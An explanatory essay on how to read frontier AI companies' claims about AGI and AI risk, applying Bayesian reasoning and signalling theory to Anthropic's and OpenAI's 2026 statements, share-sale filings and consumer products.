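# Reading AI companies' intentions from their actions, and judging their claims of world-changing impact

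## What do the leading AI companies claim, and why is it disputed that they mean it?

OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google DeepMind are frontier companies, meaning they develop the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Their leaders say they are building systems that could transform the economy within years and might escape human control if things go badly. These leaders also have products to sell and investors to satisfy, so people have long disputed whether they mean what they say.

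The dispute over whether AI companies mean what they say can be seen in early June 2026, when people at Anthropic and OpenAI argued for making a slowdown in AI development possible while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. On 1 June Anthropic (2026) announced that it had submitted a confidential draft S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before a public share sale. Three days later it published *When AI builds itself*, in which Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. On 8 June OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, Altman and Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Built for broad benefit* an international organisation that would make a coordinated slowdown possible. The same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Confidential submission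 of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) that it had also recently filed. Anthropic listed its shares in November, while OpenAI postponed its listing to the first half of 2027, according to Stephan in *Finanzierungsprobleme werfen Fragen zum OpenAI-IPO auf*.

The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* offers two readings of that fortnight. The charitable reading is that both companies think the risks are real and want rules that would also bind their competitors. The uncharitable reading is that calling for international coordination requires nothing of them, their real commitments are the share sales and product launches (Anthropic released its most capable public model to date on 9 June), and the warnings protect their reputations. The timing alone doesn't show which reading is right, because a company would need a great deal of capital whether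 it sincerely expected dangerous AI and wanted to be at the front when it came, or expected no such thing and wanted to be rich.

### Key terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most cognitive work. The companies' definitions differ from this one and from each other. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" has too many associations with science fiction, Business Insider reported in October 2024. *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats his definition, which requires, among other things, that a model be "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", such as biology, programming and mathematics.

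Suppose that in 2028 a model proves theorems and designs drugs better than any laureate, but employers still pay people for most of the work they need, because it requires hands or because clients insist on a person. The model would pass Amodei's test of intelligence but fail OpenAI's test of economic value. Even OpenAI's test is open to argument, since "most" could refer to hours, wages or occupations. In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki did not define AGI, and they used the term in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They wrote of a transition to "the post-AGI world", which makes AGI a historical threshold, and of giving everyone on Earth "a personal AGI", which makes it a product. Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term", according to a CNBC headline that Lockwood cites in his notes. Anyone who promises AGI by a certain year without defining it can choose the definition when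 that year arrives. Undefined forecasts are also hard to compare. Lockwood records that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, expected AGI to "start to emerge" between 2030 and 2035, and that the head of the Chinese company Baidu put it more than ten years off. These dates alone don't show that one man is more optimistic than the other, because they may refer to different events.

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The term refers to AI's consequences, whereas AGI refers to its abilities. Altman (2026) made a claim about consequences in April, writing in *Our principles* that what people can do with AI "will dwarf what people could do with steam engines or electricity". In June, Amodei explicitly compared AI to the industrial revolution in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. AI's abilities and consequences can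 change at different rates. Anthropic expects major changes in the world even if AI had stopped improving in mid-2026. It also acknowledges that an AI able to improve itself would not immediately change how factories or markets work, because some things would still take time. For example, learning what a drug does over decades of use takes decades.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems designing and building their own, more capable successors, but sources differ on how much of this the AI must do alone. Anthropic's essay requires a system that can do it "fully autonomously", a condition that might never be met and that the company says no system meets yet. Scientific American, reporting on the essay, relaxed the condition to "little human input". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied the term to AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research, which was already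 happening.

Hype consists of claims that raise expectations beyond what the speaker's evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes them. Some scholars include a motive in the definition. *Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026), a study of how ChatGPT became a sensation, defines hype as the emotional staging and circulation of promises that are "opportunistically exaggerated and implausible". On that definition nobody can hype a product by honest mistake, so calling a claim hype settles the question of sincerity before anyone has looked at the evidence.

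### Kinds of claim

Much of what the companies say falls into four kinds: reports of present capability, forecasts, statements of intention, and statements of value or mission. Each kind needs a different check.

Anthropic's essay of 4 June contains a good example of a capability report. It says that, as of May 2026, Claude had written "more than 80% of the code we merge into Anthropic's codebase". The claim has a number and a date, but only people with access to the codebase can verify it. The number also depends on which code is counted. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. A share of code also does not translate directly into a gain in output. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but adds that this is "almost certainly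 an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

On 8 June, Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, AI systems working alongside OpenAI's own staff may be doing "a significant fraction of our research". This forecast would be hard to prove wrong, because it says only "may", leaves "a significant fraction" undefined and has humans working with the AI. Clark's forecast of May 2026, which Axios reported, is easier to test. He gave a chance of over 60% that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. One outcome cannot refute a probability, but it counts for or against the forecaster, and "fully" sets a definite threshold that OpenAI's wording lacks. Forecasts with relative dates are also hard to test, because the deadline moves each time the forecast is repeated. In January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could arrive within one to two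 years. In June he wrote that it was likely if existing trends held for "only a year or two longer". Both statements may turn out correct, but a fair test would hold each one to the deadline it had when he made it.

Anthropic wrote on 4 June that if systems existed to verify that others had stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did so too. Since nobody has built those systems, Anthropic can keep its word indefinitely without slowing down. The company argues that a pause by one laboratory would mostly change who is in front. If so, a conditional promise is the only sensible one to make, and it need not be an evasion. OpenAI's plan of 8 June contains no equivalent statement of the company's own intentions. Altman and Pachocki described what an international body should make possible but did not say what OpenAI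 would do under it.

The fourth kind is the least testable. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) opened its public policy agenda with its mission to ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity". People Matters' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* quotes a letter to prospective shareholders in which Anthropic's founders called their company "deeply values-driven". Such statements have no deadline or measure. They mean something specific only when the company has to choose between its mission and money.

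### Audiences

The companies address several audiences at once, and each rewards different things. Investors pay for the prospect of growth, and talk of danger does not seem to put them off. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company told investors in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom* reports that investors had still ordered roughly six times as many shares as were on sale by the fourth day of the company's presentations to them.

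Recruits can choose between several employers that pay extremely well, so a sense of purpose counts for more with them. Anthropic acknowledged this when it warned investors that employees who had joined for its safety mission could lose trust in management if they thought the company was falling short. Amodei also asks new hires to tell the rival companies they turned down why they did so, according to a December 2026 Fortune headline that ran beside Pejic's *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*.

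Customers want a tool that works now, and forecasts matter to them mainly as a reason to start early. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, Anthropic described individual users in its S-1 as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", meaning that people who like Claude at home press their employers to buy it. Regulators can hear a company out and eventually impose rules that its competitors must also obey. Amodei addressed them directly in his June essay, where he proposed that frontier models undergo mandatory third-party testing, similar to aircraft certification, and that government be able to block a release. A conditional offer to pause makes most sense as a message to rivals, since only they can fulfil the condition.

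If a company says that its models may soon build their own successors, an investor may take this as a sign of future growth, a young researcher as an invitation to join, an official as a reason to legislate, and a competitor as a reason to hurry. Because the same claim reaches all of them, showing that it helps the company with one audience does not establish why the company made it.

### Sincerity, follow-through and truth

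Much of the argument over these claims mixes up three questions: whether the speaker believes the claim, whether the company will act on it, and whether it is true. Suppose a company's leaders announce that AI systems will do most of its research within two years, and that it will reorganise itself accordingly. All eight combinations of yes and no answers to these questions are possible.

| Do the leaders believe it? | Does the company act on it? | Is it true? | How this could come about |
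|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The company buys computing power, stops hiring junior researchers, and the systems arrive. |
| Yes | Yes | No | It does the same, progress stalls, and it has the bills to pay. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Managers resist the change and hire as before; the systems arrive anyway. |
| Yes | No | No | The same inertia saves the company from an expensive mistake. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The leaders reorganise to please investors, and the results surprise them. |
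| No | Yes | No | They spend the investors' money on a plan they never believed in, and it fails. |
| No | No | Yes | They repeat a line that raises funds, and a rival builds the systems. |
| No | No | No | The announcement was a bluff from beginning to end. |

A sincere claim about AI's impact can easily be wrong. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from across its research teams how much more they produced with its newest model than they would have without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. These employees had little to gain from misleading their employer, and they knew their own work well. Anthropic still expects that the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because research by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, found that developers can overestimate how much AI speeds them up. If researchers can misjudge AI's effect on their own recent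 work, sincere belief is weak evidence for a claim about the whole economy in 2028.

Critics also accuse AI companies of not acting on their stated beliefs. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that a laboratory that wants AI to slow down and has the best model should bar itself from using that model for frontier research. Anthropic had done the opposite. Howard does not want a slowdown himself, but he objects to the inconsistency. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause achieves little partly answers him, but his proposal is narrower than a pause, since the company could still sell the model to everyone else. Even if he is entirely right about Anthropic's conduct, recursive self-improvement could still be two years away.

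### The main positions

One camp holds that the claims are marketing. Bareis makes an academic version of this argument, based on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. He argues that the people who drive hype are not exactly lying, because they do not care whether what they say is true. He draws on company websites, public statements by prominent technology figures and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. These sources are good evidence of what people promised and how the press passed it on, but poor evidence of indifference to truth, which is a state of mind. His list of figures also includes the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, neither of whom runs a company that sells chatbots.

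The companies say that their claims are sincere and roughly right. Anthropic bases its case on measured trends, above all the length of task that AI can complete, which it says has been doubling about every four months. It grants that this trend may flatten but reports no sign of that so far.

The claims may also be sincere but biased. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join a company that is trying to build it. There they work among colleagues who agree with them, and they hold shares that rise if others come to agree too. Amodei made a related criticism in 2024, in a passage that Business Insider quoted, when he complained of AI company leaders who talk as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation.

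The remaining position is that a company has no single belief to be sincere about. Altman and Pachocki wrote of "our internal belief" about March 2028, which implies that OpenAI has one. Anthropic was more careful when it reported that its staff had not reached full consensus on the quality of Claude's code, and when it labelled the employees' remarks in its essay as individual views. A researcher who expects recursive self-improvement by 2028 may work at the same company as a finance officer who is planning for 2035, and an advertising campaign or a supply contract may reflect only one person's expectations.

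## When is a statement or an action evidence of what a company believes?

Outsiders cannot observe an AI company's beliefs, whether it has one or several. They have to infer them from what the company publishes, signs, sells and postpones. Economists and philosophers worked out much of the theory of such inference decades ago, mostly with job applicants, salesmen and shoppers in mind. The theory also applies to AI companies, though some of its assumptions fit them badly.

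### Likelihood ratios

An observation supports a hypothesis if it is more probable when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio is the first of these probabilities divided by the second. Bayes' rule, written in odds, shows how far the observation should move someone's opinion:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

Northlight is an invented AI company whose leaders may believe their next model could be dangerous. An outsider who has no idea whether they believe this starts at even odds, or 50%. Northlight then publicly warns about the model. In this example, leaders who believed in the danger would issue such a warning with probability 0.7, and leaders who didn't would still do so with probability 0.35, because a warning also makes the product sound powerful. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds become 2 to 1, and the outsider should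 now be 67% confident that the leaders believe the model could be dangerous.

Suppose that Northlight had instead delayed the model by six months for testing and given up the revenue. If believing leaders would do this with probability 0.3 and the others with probability 0.03, the ratio is 10 and the outsider's confidence rises to 91%. A delay is much better evidence than a warning, even though most believing leaders would not delay, because only the ratio matters. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, calls a signal neutral if it is equally probable whatever the truth is, so that it changes no one's opinion. A press release saying that a company takes safety seriously is close to neutral.

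If Northlight does not delay, the same numbers apply. Leaders who believe would release on schedule with probability 0.7 and the others with probability 0.97, so the ratio is about 0.72 and the outsider's confidence falls from 50% to 42%. Releasing on schedule is therefore only weak evidence of disbelief, even though a delay would have been strong evidence of belief. The two outcomes also can't both be evidence for the same conclusion. A critic who thinks a delay would be a publicity stunt and no evidence either way has to accept that a release on schedule is no evidence of disbelief.

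Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the observations are independent, given what the leaders believe. Ten independent warnings would turn even odds into odds of more than 1,000 to 1, but if Northlight's press office chose danger as its theme in January, the other nine warnings follow from that decision and add almost no evidence. The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who began at 10% would reach 18% after the warning and then 53% after the delay, so two people can agree about every piece of evidence and still disagree about the company. These figures all concern what the leaders believe, and how much that belief should change a forecast is a separate question.

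### Cheap talk

Cheap talk is a statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that it isn't worthless. It has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, but people act on it, and a speaker can be hurt when a listener acts on a false belief.

In their example, a job applicant, Sally, knows her own ability, and an employer, Rayco, has a demanding job and an undemanding one. If Sally would be bored in a job below her ability and miserable in one above it, she has no reason to lie, and Rayco can believe what she says about her ability. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless of her ability, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, so Rayco learns nothing from her claim.

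An AI company can be in either position. When it tells a supplier how many chips it will need next year, both an overstatement and an understatement will cost it money. When it tells investors that AGI is near, it may want them to think so whether or not it is. Much of what it says lies somewhere between these cases, and Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out what happens there. They proved that an informed speaker whose interests partly diverge from the listener's will, in equilibrium, reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side would gain by behaving differently, given what the other does.)

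A numerical example shows why some information still reaches the audience. Suppose Northlight's progress towards AGI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and only Northlight knows it. The audience wants to estimate the number correctly, but Northlight wants the estimate to be 0.1 too high. Exact reports cannot work, because Northlight would add 0.1 if the audience believed them, and 0.2 if the audience subtracted 0.1 to compensate.

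Northlight can communicate credibly with two vague messages. When the loss to each side grows with the square of the error, a formula in Wolitzky's MIT *Lecture 4* (2024) gives a boundary of 0.3 between them. If Northlight says "below 0.3", the audience estimates 0.15, the middle of that range, and if it says "above 0.3", the audience estimates 0.65. Suppose the truth is 0.25 and Northlight wants the audience to estimate 0.35. The honest message produces an estimate 0.20 too low for Northlight and the dishonest one an estimate 0.30 too high, so Northlight tells the truth, even though it would prefer to exaggerate slightly.

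With a bias of 0.05, the same formula allows three messages instead of two. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the audience can learn nothing from any message. A vague statement is therefore not necessarily evasive, because an incentive to exaggerate makes messages less precise before it makes them uninformative. When Altman and Pachocki write that AI may be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, a reader who knows that OpenAI gains from optimism might reasonably take this to mean "a good deal" without trying to infer a percentage.

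A speaker who always wants to make the same impression can still be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two products who only cares about making a sale. The buyer would learn nothing if the seller praised both. But the seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and saying so raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, a company's statement that its model is more worrying in cyber-attacks than in biology may be more informative than its statement that the model is worrying. Wolitzky warns that this kind of result may be fragile because it depends on the speaker being exactly indifferent between the messages, which a company would not be if it preferred regulators to look at biology rather than cyber-attacks.

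*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) shows that a second audience can make a speaker's claims to the first more credible or less. If Northlight boasts to investors that its model can break into any bank, regulators hear the boast too. The prospect of stricter rules gives Northlight a reason not to exaggerate, so investors have more reason to believe the claim. But Northlight might keep quiet in public about a dangerous flaw that it would have disclosed to a regulator in private, because it fears losing customers.

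Cheap talk does not have to inform anyone. If listeners ignore everything a company says, it has no reason to say anything informative, and if its statements are uninformative, listeners are right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and one always exists. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd as a description of people who share a language. They argue that people start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask something like "Why would she want me to think that?"

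The evidence suggests that statements can be informative even when they are easy to make. In the laboratory experiments of *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009), less information got through when the interests of speaker and listener diverged, as the theory predicts, but speakers revealed more of the truth than purely selfish speakers would have. *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) examined millions of online negotiations and found that items listed at multiples of $100 received offers 8% to 12% lower but were 15% to 25% more likely to sell. Sellers could use a round number to signal that they would take less for a quick sale, and buyers could believe the signal because sellers who were willing to wait had no reason to send it. Neither result transfers directly to a chief executive with a communications department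 and billions of dollars at stake, but both are reasons not to dismiss everything a company says just because it was easy to say.

### Costly signals

An expensive act may be credible when talk is not. The classic treatment, *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), is about employers who cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In its example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. Members of either group can acquire education, which does not affect their productivity. An amount *y* of education costs *y* for a member of Group I but only *y*/2 for a member of Group II, because abler people find studying easier.

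Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, *y\**, and 1 to everyone else. A member of Group I who gets the education is left with 2 − *y\**, and will not enrol if this is less than 1. A member of Group II who gets it is left with 2 − *y\**/2, and will enrol if this is more than 1. Both conditions hold when *y\** is between 1 and 2. At 1.5, for example, members of Group I would be left with 0.5 and do not enrol, while members of Group II are left with 1.25 and do. The employers' assumption then turns out to be correct, and education separates the groups perfectly.

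If education cost both groups the same, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. So an expensive act is a signal only if its cost differs between those who have the trait and those who lack it. For beliefs, this means the act must cost a disbeliever more than it costs a believer, after subtracting what each expects to gain from it.

Whether Northlight's delay meets this condition depends on how much the publicity is worth. Suppose the delay loses the company $1 billion in revenue, whatever its leaders believe, and brings favourable publicity worth $300 million. Leaders who think the model is harmless would lose $700 million by delaying, so they will not delay. Leaders who think it is dangerous might value the harm they expect to avoid at $900 million, which gives them a net gain of $200 million, so they will delay. If the publicity is instead worth $1.2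 billion, perhaps because a share sale is near, both kinds of leader will delay. The delay is then not evidence of what they believe, even though it loses the company just as much revenue.

Spence also notes that people may acquire education in response to the wages on offer, without thinking of it as a signal. A company's actions can likewise be informative when it has no audience in mind, and they are then often easier to interpret because the company was not seeking publicity. Spence distinguishes signals, which a person can change, from indices, such as age, which a person cannot. What a company's founders wrote before they had anything to sell is close to an index because they cannot change it now, although their views may have changed since.

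AI companies fit Spence's model poorly in two respects. First, Spence chose job applicants because they enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. AI companies make public statements constantly and keep returning to investors for money, so a false statement may hurt them later even if it does no harm today, provided that someone can eventually show it to be false. An undated forecast avoids that risk. Second, Spence's employers learn how productive people are after hiring them and correct their assumptions to match. Nobody checks the private beliefs of a hundred chief executives against their behaviour in the same way. The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.03 are therefore judgments, and anyone who uses such figures should check how much the answer changes if they are wrong. For instance, if the 0.03 should have been 0.15, the ratio falls from 10 to 2, and the delay is no stronger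 evidence than the warning.

### Checkable facts and silence

Some statements are neither cheap nor costly in these senses, because the listener can verify them. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) illustrates this with boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and can't lie about the number, because buyers will count them later, but can stay silent. A seller with 100 apples will say so. Buyers then know that a silent seller has at most 99, which gives a seller with 99 a reason to speak up too, and so on down. Buyers should therefore conclude that a silent seller's box is empty. They should also take "at least six apples" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven.

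Milgrom reached the same conclusion about a salesman with several facts to report. If the buyer can tell that the salesman is withholding something, the buyer assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest fact reported. It is sensible to read the test results in an announcement of a new AI model the same way. If Northlight ran 50 tests and published ten, a reader should assume that the other 40 went no better than the worst of the ten.

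A company's silence suggests bad news only if the audience knows that the company has the information, disclosing it has few downsides, and outsiders can check the claim afterwards. If Northlight is known to have tested its model for help with both cyber-attacks and biological weapons, and publishes only the first result, readers have reason to suspect that the second was bad. That suspicion is much weaker if publishing the result would teach someone how to make a weapon. Silence about research progress is harder to interpret, because a company has reason to hide good results from its competitors as well as bad results from its investors. Anthropic's figure for Claude's share of its code does not meet the conditions either, since outsiders cannot check it.

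For qualities that nobody can check, Grossman suggests warranties. A lawyer cannot easily prove to a client that he is good, but he can offer to take $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. In Grossman's model, buyers conclude that a product is poor if the seller offers less than a full warranty. An AI company could in principle agree to compensate its customers if a promised system did not arrive by a given date. But a refusal would be only weak evidence that the company doubts its claim. Grossman's seller has many units to sell, so the losses on the bad ones average out. A company that promises AGI by 2028 would be making a single bet, which it might sensibly refuse even if it were 80% confident.

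*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and checkable disclosure as the two ends of a continuum. A podcast remark is close to cheap talk, a dated forecast on the company's website is further from it, and a filing for which the company could be liable is further still. Kartik (2003), in *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, notes that speakers usually have several such channels at once, and that misstatement has consequences for the speaker in at least some of them. When a company makes a bold claim in an interview and a cautious one on the same subject in a filing, the filing is generally the better guide to what its leaders would defend if challenged, though lawyers have their own reasons for caution.

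### Revealed preference and its limits

Many critics would rather ignore what companies say and look only at what they do. This approach has a respected precedent in economics. Paul Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938) proposed basing the theory of demand on what shoppers buy, with no assumptions about the satisfaction they feel. It required only that shoppers be consistent: if a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she does not buy the second at other prices when she could have afforded the first. Economists came to call this revealed preference, which means inferring what an agent wants from what it chooses among the options it had.

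The inference works for shoppers because an economist can see their budgets and the prices they face, and can assume they know what they are buying. A company deciding whether to release an AI model does not know what will happen if it does. Its choice depends on what it believes will happen, what it wants, and what it can afford or is permitted to do. Someone who observes only the choice cannot work out all three from it. Here are six versions of Northlight.

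| What the leaders believe about the model | What they want most | What limits them | What Northlight does |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is dangerous | To avoid doing harm | Nothing pressing | Delays |
| It is harmless | To look careful before a share sale | Nothing pressing | Delays |
| It is harmless | Revenue | Too few chips to serve customers before spring | Delays |
| It is dangerous | To avoid doing harm | Cash for only three more months | Releases |
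| It is dangerous | To stay ahead of a less careful rival | Nothing pressing | Releases |
| It is harmless | Revenue | Nothing pressing | Releases |

Some companies that delay hold each of these beliefs, and so do some that release. OpenAI's advertising, which some critics read as a sign that it doubts AGI is near, is hard to interpret for the same reason. Anyone who says that a company "doesn't act as if it believed" its own warnings is assuming what the company's goal is and what constraints it faces, usually without saying so.

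Actions can still be evidence of belief, because we can include goals and constraints in the probabilities we use in Bayes' rule. The figure of 0.3 for believing leaders might come from a 50% chance that they put safety above revenue and a 60% chance that they can afford to lose six months of sales. Suppose the outsider then learns that Northlight had too few chips to serve the model before spring. Its leaders would have had to delay whatever they believed, so both probabilities rise to nearly 1, the ratio falls to 1, and the outsider's confidence drops from 91% back to 50%. Choices that a company made when it had the cash, chips and legal freedom to do otherwise are therefore better evidence of what it believes.

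A second action can also help decide between explanations that fit the first equally well. Leaders who delay a model because they fear it would be expected to restrict its use inside the company too. If Northlight's engineers meanwhile give the model free access to every system in the company, the explanation in the first row of the table becomes hard to defend and the one in the second row becomes more plausible. Howard made this kind of argument when he complained that Anthropic kept using its best model for frontier research.

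### Whose belief is it?

So far Northlight's leaders have all agreed with one another. In *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit (2011) argue that an organisation can be an agent in its own right, acting on its own beliefs and goals, but also show that its beliefs need not match those of its members in any simple way. In their best-known example, three people vote on three connected propositions. The version below uses Northlight's directors as the voters.

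| | Current trends will hold until 2028 | If they hold, AI will do most of our research by 2028 | AI will do most of our research by 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. A accepts both premises and the conclusion. B expects the trends to hold but doubts they will lead that far, and C thinks they would lead that far but expects them to break. Yet two of the three directors accept each premise, and two reject the conclusion. If Northlight publishes the first two majority views in a research essay and bases its hiring plan on the third, an outsider who compares the documents will find a contradiction and may well suspect a lie, even though nobody has lied.

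Northlight could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the premises and accepting whatever follows, but its official position would then be that AI will do most of its research by 2028, which two of its three directors do not believe. It could instead vote only on the conclusion, but then it would have no agreed reasons for it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no procedure, including majority voting, can guarantee a complete and consistent group view while accepting every consistent combination of individual views, giving all members equal weight and treating all propositions alike.

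A company's statements can be inconsistent because it delegates forecasts to different departments. The research department estimates how fast models will improve, the finance department estimates what customers will pay for, and nobody has to reconcile the two, although a founder with enough control can impose a single view. An inconsistency between a company's statements is therefore weaker evidence of insincerity than the same inconsistency would be in one person. It becomes stronger evidence if someone points it out, the people in charge have the power to resolve it, and they keep saying one thing while planning for another.

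The beliefs that usually matter are those that guide the company's large decisions, so it helps to know who made a statement or decision and what else that person controls. A researcher's remark that AGI is two years away is good evidence of what he believes, but it is evidence of the company's plans only to the extent that people like him influence the budget.

### What would it have done if it believed the opposite?

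In practice, much of this theory comes down to asking what the company would have said or done if it believed the opposite. If it would have said or done the same thing, the statement or action isn't evidence either way, however sincere or cynical it looks. The comparison has to keep the company's goals and constraints the same, or it will test something other than the belief.

The opposite belief also has to be one that people in the industry might hold. Suppose Northlight builds an enormous data centre, and would do so with probability 0.9 if its leaders expected AGI by 2028. If they instead expected AI to be a profitable technology that improves gradually, they might build it with probability 0.7, and the ratio is about 1.3. If they thought AI was worthless, the probability might be 0.05 and the ratio would be 18, but hardly anyone who runs an AI company thinks that.

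Under this test, the events of June 2026 look like weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders expect fast progress. If they had expected slow progress, they would probably still have needed capital and filed for a share sale, so the filing is close to neutral. They would have been somewhat less likely to publish an essay arguing for the option to pause AI development, since it invites rules that would bind Anthropic too. But the essay also brought attention and required little of the company, so a ratio much above 2 would be hard to defend. Anthropic's conditional promise to slow down is weaker evidence than the essay, because leaders who expected slow progress could have made it without risk.

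Howard's proposal would have been a better signal, because leaders who expected slow progress would have given up a useful research tool and gained little beyond good press. Anthropic did not adopt it, but that is only weak evidence against its sincerity. Leaders who fear self-improving AI may also keep using their best model, for the same reason Anthropic gives for not pausing alone.

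## Do advertising and consumer apps show that OpenAI doubts AGI is near?

At the end of September 2025 OpenAI released Sora, an iPhone app in which people made short videos with AI and scrolled through other people's. In mid-October Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Sora the Beginning of the End for OpenAI?*, took these as signs that the company had stopped believing its own forecasts. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

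1. A company that still expected its technology to run large parts of the economy soon would not chase advertising money with AI videos or consider offering erotica.
2. OpenAI is doing both.
3. So OpenAI no longer expects it.

Newport was struck that OpenAI had released Sora at all, and thought it hardly mattered whether it lasted. A participant in *Why is OpenAI releasing products like Sora and Atlas*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, had a similar reaction, agreeing with the YouTuber Hank Green that one wouldn't expect people who thought they were building AGI to sell ads like a social media company.

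The second premise was partly a prediction. When Newport wrote, neither Sora nor ChatGPT had ads, and ChatGPT still refused to write erotica. Altman had said only that he was open to ads. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, from the same month, he said he had learned from Instagram that ads "don't always suck", but he did not yet know what OpenAI's would look like.

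The conclusion also assumes that OpenAI once believed AGI was near, and Newport's evidence for that is weak. He cites a 2021 essay in which Altman predicted, without giving a date, great economic change "sooner than most people believe", and Altman's comparison of GPT-5 to the first atomic bomb test. His other example is a forecast about white-collar jobs by Amodei, who runs a different company. Newport ends with a weaker claim, that OpenAI has found its technology not powerful enough on its own to deliver a new world "all at once". Someone who expects AGI by 2028 could agree with that, since offices and factories would take years to change. But most of the disagreement is about the first premise.

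### Why a believer might sell advertising

Altman told critics of Sora on Twitter that OpenAI mostly needed capital to build AI that can do science, and that "almost all of our research effort" was going into AGI (quoted in Griffin 2025, *Our AI leaders promised us cures for diseases and even computer gods*). He added that it was nice to make people smile along the way, and that when ChatGPT came out, people had also asked where AGI was. He told Stratechery that he expected OpenAI's revenue to pay for its enormous data-centre deals.

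This is a good defence of advertising in ChatGPT, which brings in money from an existing product, but a poor defence of Sora. Altman conceded in the same interview that many people were using Sora to make jokes for three friends, and that no ad model could cover the cost. An app that loses money on every video does not finance AGI unless its users start paying or it impresses investors. One participant in the LessWrong thread suggested that Sora was meant to make fundraising easier.

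Consumer products might also help OpenAI train better models. People in the thread argued that AGI would need to understand how the physical world behaves, which a video model has to learn. But training a video model does not require a social feed. They also argued that AGI would do much of its work through a web browser, so Atlas, the browser OpenAI launched in October 2025, would supply useful training data. But OpenAI said it would not train on what people did in Atlas by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI is launching a web browser called Atlas* (2025). OpenAI did still learn something from the browser. Tsai's *Sunsetting ChatGPT Atlas* quotes OpenAI's James Sun thanking its users for showing how agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can help people work on the web.

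The person who started the thread wondered whether OpenAI had too few AI researchers to go any faster, in which case other staff could build products without slowing the research. The Atlantic reported that Altman had described OpenAI as four companies in one: a consumer business, an infrastructure project, a research lab and an incubator for new ideas. But Fidji Simo, who was in charge of applications, later told staff in a memo that having so many separate products was slowing development, according to iClarified's *OpenAI Plans Desktop 'Superapp' to Combine ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas Browser* (2026). Her memo undermines the idea that OpenAI could build products without slowing its research, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI's leaders doubted AGI, since ambitious people often overestimate how much they can do at once.

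A consumer business also insures OpenAI against AGI arriving late. Suppose Altman thought there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. In the other 40% of cases, OpenAI would need years of revenue from ordinary software to pay its very large computing bills. One participant in the thread similarly argued that ordinary business would let OpenAI survive if AGI took decades. This partly supports Newport, because a company certain that AGI was near would not need the insurance, but a 60% chance by 2030 would still be an extraordinary belief.

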